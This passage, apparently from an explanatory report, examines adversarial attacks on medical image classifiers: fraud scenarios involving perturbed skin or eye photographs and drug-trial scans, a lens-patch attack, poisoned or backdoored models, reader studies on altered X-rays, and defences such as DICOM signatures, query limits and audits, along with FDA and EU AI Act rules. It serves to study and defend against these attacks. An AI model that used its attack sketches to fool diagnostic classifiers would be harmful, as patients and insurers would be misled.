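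Other providers shape their claims without lying. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor chose it for its effect on the insurer's decision. The team sees these habits as informal adversarial behaviour, and expects it to spread to images as insurers start asking for them as proof.

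The preprint also discusses drug companies and insurers. Regulators increasingly let companies use scans to measure how patients respond to a drug. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. Insurers save money when doctors perform fewer procedures.

Many people and systems handle an image before anyone acts on it. According to *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, someone could alter a pathology image at virtually every stage between the glass slide and the result. Finlayson and colleagues write that checking images at every stage would be costly, and that hospitals are slow to fix weaknesses in their software. In 2013, most US hospitals still coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978.

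### Would an attacker need an adversarial example?

These motives apply to any kind of fraud. A perturbation is worth the trouble only if the attacker can alter the image, a simpler fraud would fail, and nobody who reads the image would overrule the software.

The dermatology scenario is based on the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might pay for removing a mole only if a classifier identified it as a melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb each photograph so that the classifier always identified a melanoma.

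The dermatologist could easily change the photograph, because they take it and send it in. Computing the perturbation would be harder, because the insurer would presumably keep its classifier private. The dermatologist would need a good substitute model or many test queries, and each query might be a claim that stays on file.

A fraudster could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, which would be simpler than perturbing an image. Finlayson and colleagues reply that skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer's software could compare each photograph with earlier images of the same patient, or search for a match among images already submitted for other patients. But a new patient may have no earlier images, and a melanoma photograph from elsewhere may match nothing on file, so a careful fraudster might pass both checks without a perturbation.

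Nobody would look at the altered photograph unless the insurer ordered an audit. An auditor might then see a harmless mole that the classifier had called a melanoma. To avoid this, the dermatologist could alter only borderline cases, on which experts disagree. The insurer could still ask for the laboratory report on the removed tissue. Altering the photograph wouldn't change that report or hide thousands of operations by one doctor.

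Perturbing a photograph therefore makes sense for a fraudster only once insurers let a classifier decide and have made it hard to swap photographs. The *Science* article describes this escalation from swapped to perturbed photographs. It is a reasonable forecast of how fraudsters might respond to new controls, but they have little need for perturbations today.

In one of the preprint's two ophthalmology scenarios, the attacker is an insurer. Suppose a government rule requires insurers to pay for vitrectomy, an operation that removes the gel inside the eye, whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could perturb mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualified.

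This is the least practical of the scenarios. The insurer would need to alter the photographs before classification, which would be difficult if the clinic ran the classifier. If the insurer ran it, raising the threshold for a positive result would be simpler and easier to pass off as a technical choice. The eye surgeon would also have examined the patient, and would probably contest a result that contradicted the examination. Surgeons normally reserve vitrectomy for advanced retinopathy, so altering mildly positive images would prevent few operations.

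In the other scenario, an ophthalmologist uses the lens patch mentioned earlier to make an outside service label every patient as diseased. The ophthalmologist needs access only to their own camera. Software may also work without a human reader in this setting. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had approved a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's input.

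However, a sticker on a lens is far out of focus, so the pattern would have to work as a blur, and the team's digital tests did not examine blurred patterns. The patch would also affect every photograph, so anyone who opened a few images or counted the results would notice.

An attacker would have the most reason to use a perturbation in a drug trial where software measures the patients' tumours. The drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment so that the tumours seemed to have shrunk. Its staff or contractors may handle the files, and the possible profit would justify a lot of effort. Swapping in other patients' scans would be simpler, but regulators might check that each scan came from the right patient.

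In a trial with a control group, the attacker would still have to know which patients had received the drug, because altering everyone's scans would make both groups seem to improve. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the fraud could succeed even if the public could later inspect the images. This is doubtful if the faked effect is large, because a radiologist who measured the tumours on the altered scans would find that they had not shrunk. It is more plausible if the effect is small, because human measurements also vary.

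### Attack or workaround?

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that a doctor who manipulates an algorithm may be correcting its mistake. He calls this a workaround, the opposite of an adversarial example. Automated systems often depend on such corrections. He cites research on Ontario welfare caseworkers, who learned to enter clients' data so that the software's decisions came closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law.

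A researcher who knows the correct label can tell a workaround from an attack. In a clinic, the correct diagnosis may be unknown, and Slee argues that the two then look the same. Both are deliberate changes to the input to get a desired output. An adversarial example is usually defined by the attacker's intention and the model's mistake, and neither is visible in the data.

In an example from the *Science* article, a doctor is certain that a patient needs a strong opioid painkiller, but the insurer's risk algorithm will refuse it. She types phrases or billing codes that she knows will get the drug approved. Whether she has attacked the algorithm or worked around its error depends on whether the patient really needs the drug.

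Slee concludes that storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera records it, as the *Science* article proposes, would block workarounds as well as attacks and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry staff. He also thinks that treating doctors as the likely attackers means adopting the insurer's point of view. He quotes an older article on doctors' dealings with insurers, which reports a suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse services they should cover, knowing that not every patient will appeal.

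Finlayson and colleagues could reply that they had already conceded a grey zone. They describe a dermatologist who photographs a mole at the angle that produces the desired answer, which is hard to call fraud because any angle is permissible. But they say that adding computed noise to an image would be overt fraud. Unlike choosing an angle, adding noise changes what the camera recorded, even if the doctor's diagnosis is right. The boundary between the grey zone and fraud can therefore depend on whether the record is honest rather than on the unknown diagnosis.

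They could also point out that a fingerprint made at capture reveals only later changes, so the dermatologist could still choose the angle and the doctor in the opioid example her words. The preprint includes a scenario about manipulation by insurers, although the *Science* article says little about it.

This reply works well for images but less well for billing codes and clinical notes, where someone can select true statements for their effect. It also assumes that doctors have an honest way to overturn a wrong result. If appeals are slow or rarely succeed, a ban on altering images would protect the insurer's money but also leave the software's errors uncorrected, and Slee's complaint would stand.

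### No documented attack so far

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre where two of them worked, also said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research.

Later papers still rely on invented cases. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks in ophthalmology, repeats the insurer scenario as a hypothetical example. In January 2026, Abtahi and colleagues described a hypothetical insider attack. Chingarande (2026), in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, imagines an intruder who puts 47 synthetic images into a hospital's archive, but says the scenario is not evidence of how common such attacks are now.

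A PubMed search for papers from 2025 onwards found no documented attack on a clinical image classifier in use. It did not cover news reports, court records or databases of AI incidents, so it could have missed a case.

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A successful attack can look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, and a hospital without a protected copy of the original image has nothing to compare the altered one with. The proportion of attacks that investigators recognise and publish is unknown, but if it were one in 100, there would be a 5% chance that 300 attacks had produced no published case.

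The lack of known cases counts against the idea that adversarial attacks are already a routine part of medical fraud. Investigators uncover plenty of false billing, and they would probably have found some perturbed images if such attacks were common. But this may only mean that few payments depend on an image classifier yet. The risk could grow if insurers or regulators began to treat a classifier's answer as final.

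### What human readers notice

Most of the attacks in earlier sections barely change the image, but a clinician who reads it may notice that the classifier's diagnosis is wrong. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) suggests that experts may catch such attacks easily, because the visible signs of disease no longer match the diagnosis. The expert would not know that an attack caused the error, because an ordinary mistake by the classifier looks the same.

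This protection is weaker for borderline images and absent if nobody reads the image. It also requires clinicians to trust their own judgement over the software's, and people often defer to automated results (automation bias). None of the reader studies below measured how often a radiologist would accept an attacked classifier's answer.

An attacker can also change the visible anatomy, so that the image and the classifier's answer agree. Zhou and colleagues trained one generative network to add signs of cancer to mammograms and another to remove them. The altered images changed a classifier's answer in 69% of the cases it had originally got right. The classifier missed 42 of 44 cancers when the signs were removed, and reported cancer in 209 of 319 normal images when signs were added. It was not very good to begin with, having found only 44 of the 74 cancers in the unaltered test images.

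Like some of the diffusion edits described earlier, these are not strictly adversarial examples, because the image itself may now show a different diagnosis.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether mammograms were real or altered. They first read 436 images, half of them altered. For training, they studied 100 sets of images, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two. Then they read 440 new images, also half altered. The table shows the share of real images and the share of altered images that they identified correctly.

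| Experience in breast imaging | Altered, before training | Altered, after | Real, before training | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the readers identified 46% of the altered images before training and 49% afterwards. Their accuracy on real images fell from 83% to 78%, so overall accuracy stayed at 64%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no loss of accuracy on real images, but the figures clearly support this only for the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years' experience caught more altered images after training mainly by calling more images fake, including about half of the real ones.

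Experience didn't predict success, and the two readers who spent the most time were the least accurate before training. Even the best reader called 6% of the real mammograms fake before training. At that rate, a reader at a clinic with 10,000 unaltered mammograms a year would wrongly suspect 600 of them.

The readers had no earlier mammograms or clinical notes, which would help in practice. But they knew that some images might be fake, which a radiologist at work has no particular reason to suspect. *CT-GAN* (2019) compares the two situations. Three radiologists diagnosed 80 chest CT scans without knowing that a generative model had added or removed lung nodules in 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. They made one error in 60 readings of the unaltered scans.

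*CT-GAN* reports average success rates of 99.2% for additions and 95.8% for removals, although 81 of 90 readings is only 90%. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise in one scan. After the team told the radiologists about the tampering and showed them 20 more scans, the success rate fell to 70% for additions but only to 90% for removals. Unlike an added nodule, a removed one leaves a reader little to examine. The radiologists also raised many false alarms, and 20 scans are too few for a precise estimate.

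A more recent study by Tordjman and colleagues, described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), included X-rays that were entirely artificial. Seventeen radiologists in six countries first assessed 154 X-rays without knowing that GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, had generated half of them. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed that some images were artificial, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Chingarande misreports this figure as 41% of the images.

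Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists were right about 75% of the images on average, with individual results from 58% to 92%. They scored 70% on a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a generator built for such images. Experience again made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than the rest. The fakes tended to be too symmetrical, with bones that were too smooth. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the images in the set that included its own fakes, while the weakest of the four AI models tested scored 56%. The tests ran from April to August 2025, so they don't cover later image generators.

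JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists in a study were about 92% accurate in their diagnoses on both real and artificial X-rays. A radiologist who doesn't notice that an X-ray is fake could therefore describe its fracture correctly and still be wrong about the patient. According to RSNA's summary, an editorial published with the study cautions that the potential to fabricate medical images is not new.

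These tests probably overstate how easily someone could replace a hospital patient's X-ray. Zhou and colleagues point out that a radiologist can usually compare an image with the patient's earlier scans and medical history, and an entirely artificial image is unlikely to match. But a patient's first scan has no earlier ones to compare it with, and an image with one small change would still match earlier scans almost everywhere.

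## Protecting image records, and what regulators require

A hospital can leave the classifier unchanged and still make it much harder to alter an image unnoticed. Most hospitals store and send images using DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a file format and network protocol. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name, the date and the scanner settings. The file typically goes from the scanner to the operator's workstation, across the hospital network to the archive, and from there to the classifier. The classifier's software then resizes the image and rescales its pixel values.

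An attacker could interfere at any of these points. The table shows whether a digital signature made by the scanner would expose the change.

| Point of attack | What the attacker could do | Exposed by the scanner's signature? |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the lens | Add a patch | No |
| Scanner | Perturb each image before the scanner signs it | No |
| Workstation or network | Perturb the file on its way to the archive | Yes |
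| Archive | Alter a stored image | Yes |
| Classifier's memory | Perturb the image after the software has checked it | No |
| Model | Poison its training data or replace its weights | No |
| Report | Change the diagnosis itself | No |

An attacker who can change the report has no need for an adversarial example.

### How a signature exposes a change

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel by one grey level changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the scanner computes the hash at capture and the classifier's software computes it again on arrival, a difference shows that the file has changed.

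A stored hash can reveal changes to an image only if the attacker can't replace the hash. Otherwise, they can alter the image and compute a new hash to match. Cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), the short checksums that catch accidental transmission errors, have the same weakness. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warns manufacturers not to rely on CRCs for security.

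A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The scanner keeps one key private and uses it to sign the hash H(x) of the image x:

s = Sign(private key, H(x))

The classifier's software receives an image x′ with the signature s and runs

Verify(public key, H(x′), s)

The check succeeds only if x′ has the hash that the scanner signed. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to create one.

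Checking a digital signature detects a change of a single grey level as reliably as a large change, so making the perturbation smaller doesn't help the attacker. An unaltered file always passes the check, so signatures avoid the false alarms that the detectors described earlier would raise.

A failed signature check does not prove an attack, because hospitals also alter files for good reasons, such as compressing the image or correcting a misspelt name in the header. The archive therefore has to keep the signed original, and the classifier's software has to check the signature before it resizes the image.

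The DICOM standard allows digital signatures inside an image file, each with a list of the parts it covers. A scanner can sign an image when it creates the file, and a member of staff can add another signature on approving it. If a signature covers only the pixels, an attacker can put one patient's name on another patient's scan, and the signature check will still succeed. DICOM also supports encrypted connections, which protect an image in transit but not in the archive.

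All of these features are optional, and good figures on how many hospitals use them are hard to find. *CT-GAN*, the 2019 study of altered lung scans, also tested a hospital's network with the hospital's permission. The researchers connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the network and intercepted scans. They reported that some vendors offered DICOM signatures but that they had not seen an archive use them. This was one team's experience, and practice may have changed since then.

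### What a signature can't stop

A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. The FDA likewise notes that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not its validity. The signature will still be valid if someone sticks a patch on the camera lens before the image is taken, or if an attacker who controls the scanner's software perturbs the image before it is signed.

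Signatures on images also do not protect against a poisoned model. A manufacturer can sign the model file, and the FDA recommends that devices confirm the authenticity of their software before running it. This check would detect weights replaced after release, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the manufacturer signed it.

Hospitals must also decide how to handle unsigned images, such as old scans and those from clinics without signing equipment. If the software accepts them without flagging them, an attacker can get an altered image through by deleting its signature. Rejecting them may delay an urgent scan. A safer rule would be to send every image that fails the check to a clinician, who reads it without the software's answer.

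An attacker who steals a scanner's private key can sign any image with it. The FDA advises manufacturers to design systems so that breaking into one device doesn't reveal the keys of others, and not to use serial numbers as keys.

### Simpler controls

A patient's earlier scans can help expose a swapped or artificial image, but rarely a small change (see the discussion of reader studies). Software could also flag a diagnosis that changes suddenly between visits, but real diseases cause such changes too.

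**Query limits.** If a service let each account submit 200 images a day, the universal attack of Koga and Takemoto, which needed at least a million queries on X-rays, would take one account nearly 14 years. An attack on a single image that needs 1,000 queries would take five days, but the service could notice it because the attacker would be submitting hundreds of near-copies of one scan. Query limits don't affect an attacker who has the model's weights or a good substitute model.

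**Independent re-reading.** A hospital can ask clinicians to read a random sample of images without seeing the software's answer, so that it can't influence them. If they re-read a share r of all images and an attacker alters k of them, the probability that the sample contains at least one altered image is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 2%, the chance of sampling at least one altered image is 87% if the attacker alters 100 images but only 2% if they alter one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a universal perturbation added to every scan, but a poor one against an attack on a particular patient. The hospital also needs to know how often clinicians and the software normally disagree, or it can't tell an attack from ordinary errors.

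For each image, a useful log would record the time, the account, the hash of the file received, and the model's version and answer. An investigator could then compare the hash with that of the archived original and find every patient whose scan went through a faulty model. The FDA recommends storing logs outside the device and recording events such as login attempts and configuration changes. These events may reveal an intruder, but they would not reveal a doctor who submits a perturbed photograph through their own account.

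### Rules in the United States

The FDA issued its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. The guidance is not binding, but part of it explains section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding. That section covers "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must have processes that give a "reasonable assurance" of security, provide updates for serious vulnerabilities and list the software components they use.

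Several of the FDA's recommendations would make it harder to tamper with images. Manufacturers should have the device verify that nobody has modified incoming data in transit or in storage. The device should also check that the data has the expected format and, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. An adversarial example would pass the format and range checks because it is a valid image with every pixel between black and white.

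Many manufacturers get FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the new device faces a greater security risk, the FDA may ask for more test data and refuse clearance if the results are inadequate. The FDA gives the example of alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. By the same reasoning, it could ask how an X-ray classifier performs under attack.

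The guidance fits retrained classifiers less well. The FDA lets manufacturers submit less security documentation for changes unlikely to affect security, such as a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the software's architecture, structure or connections. Retraining a network on new images seems to fit this description, but it can introduce a backdoor or make the network easier to attack.

On 6 January 2025, the FDA published a separate 67-page draft on AI-enabled devices, which recommends managing risks over a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft's examples of threats to these devices include data poisoning and model evasion (the use of adversarial examples). The final version, which would not be binding, was still on the FDA's "B-list" in February 2026, meaning the FDA will publish it if resources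 permit.

### Rules in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also explicitly requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness to natural changes in the input from robustness to deliberate ones. Article 15 of the Act is divided similarly, with errors and faults covered in its fourth paragraph and attacks in its fifth. The fifth paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not describe a dermatologist authorised to submit photographs. But that paragraph's list of measures covers any input designed to cause a mistake, whoever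 submits it.

The group of national representatives that coordinates the EU's medical device rules says an AI device is high-risk if those rules require a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, to check it (MDCG, 2025). Devices in class IIa and above need this check, and software that helps to diagnose disease is normally in one of these classes. A classifier that a hospital builds for its own use under the exemption for in-house devices does not need the check. A hospital could therefore fine-tune a public network on the Kermany images and use it on patients without falling under Article 15 by this route.

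Manufacturers of high-risk devices have to follow both the medical device rules and the AI Act, although they can combine the paperwork. According to MDCG, the medical device rules cover software risks but do not explicitly address those specific to AI. The AI Act adds requirements for AI-specific risks, along with a duty to build in automatic logging.

The duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Medical devices now have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than originally planned. Uses listed separately in the Act, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, now have until 2 December 2027. This earlier deadline might therefore apply to a public insurer's classifier that decides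 whether to pay for treatment.

Many devices will remain outside Article 15 even after August 2028. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Manufacturers' duties under the AI Act could also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where they can skip the Act's requirements because other product rules give equal or better protection. Such an exemption would be hard to justify for adversarial examples if the medical device rules do not explicitly cover AI-specific risks.

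On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a bigger change, which would take medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, 2026). The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to these devices directly, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The July 2026 amendment made that change only for machinery. MedTech Europe, an industry association that had argued for a single set of rules for its sector, regretted in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices had not received similar treatment.

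### Should there be a minimum robust accuracy?

None of these rules requires a stated level of robust accuracy. Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it does not mention accuracy under attack.

A minimum standard would define "appropriate". One manufacturer can now test its classifier with a weak attack and another with a strong one, and both can claim their classifiers are robust. Ghamizi and colleagues found that academic researchers often choose weak attacks. Manufacturers have even less reason to look for strong ones, because they have products to sell. A fixed test would let hospitals compare products and give regulators something to enforce.

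A useless classifier can meet a minimum for robust accuracy alone. A program that labels every Kermany X-ray "pneumonia" has a robust accuracy of 73% against every possible attack, because its answer never changes. A rule would at least have to set minimums for both sensitivity and specificity under attack.

A robustness test required by regulators would have to specify the attack, the norm, the perturbation budget and the image size, and manufacturers would then train for that test. Adversarial training protected the ResNet of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues against one kind of attack but made it more vulnerable to another. A mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classification would not depend on the strength of the attack used in testing, but current guarantees cover perturbations too small to be much use for full-size scans.

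The strongest objection to a minimum robustness requirement is that it could force every hospital to accept the loss of sensitivity that adversarial training can cause. The right trade-off varies between hospitals because it depends on who can alter the images and whether a clinician reads them.

Mandatory disclosure would be a better first step than a minimum robustness score. Manufacturers would report sensitivity and specificity without an attack, under a standard set of attacks, and under an attack designed for their own system, but would not have to reach a particular score. The AI Act already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, so the Commission could develop the standard tests under existing law. A minimum score would be easier to justify where a classifier's output determines payment or treatment without review by a human who might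 notice an error.
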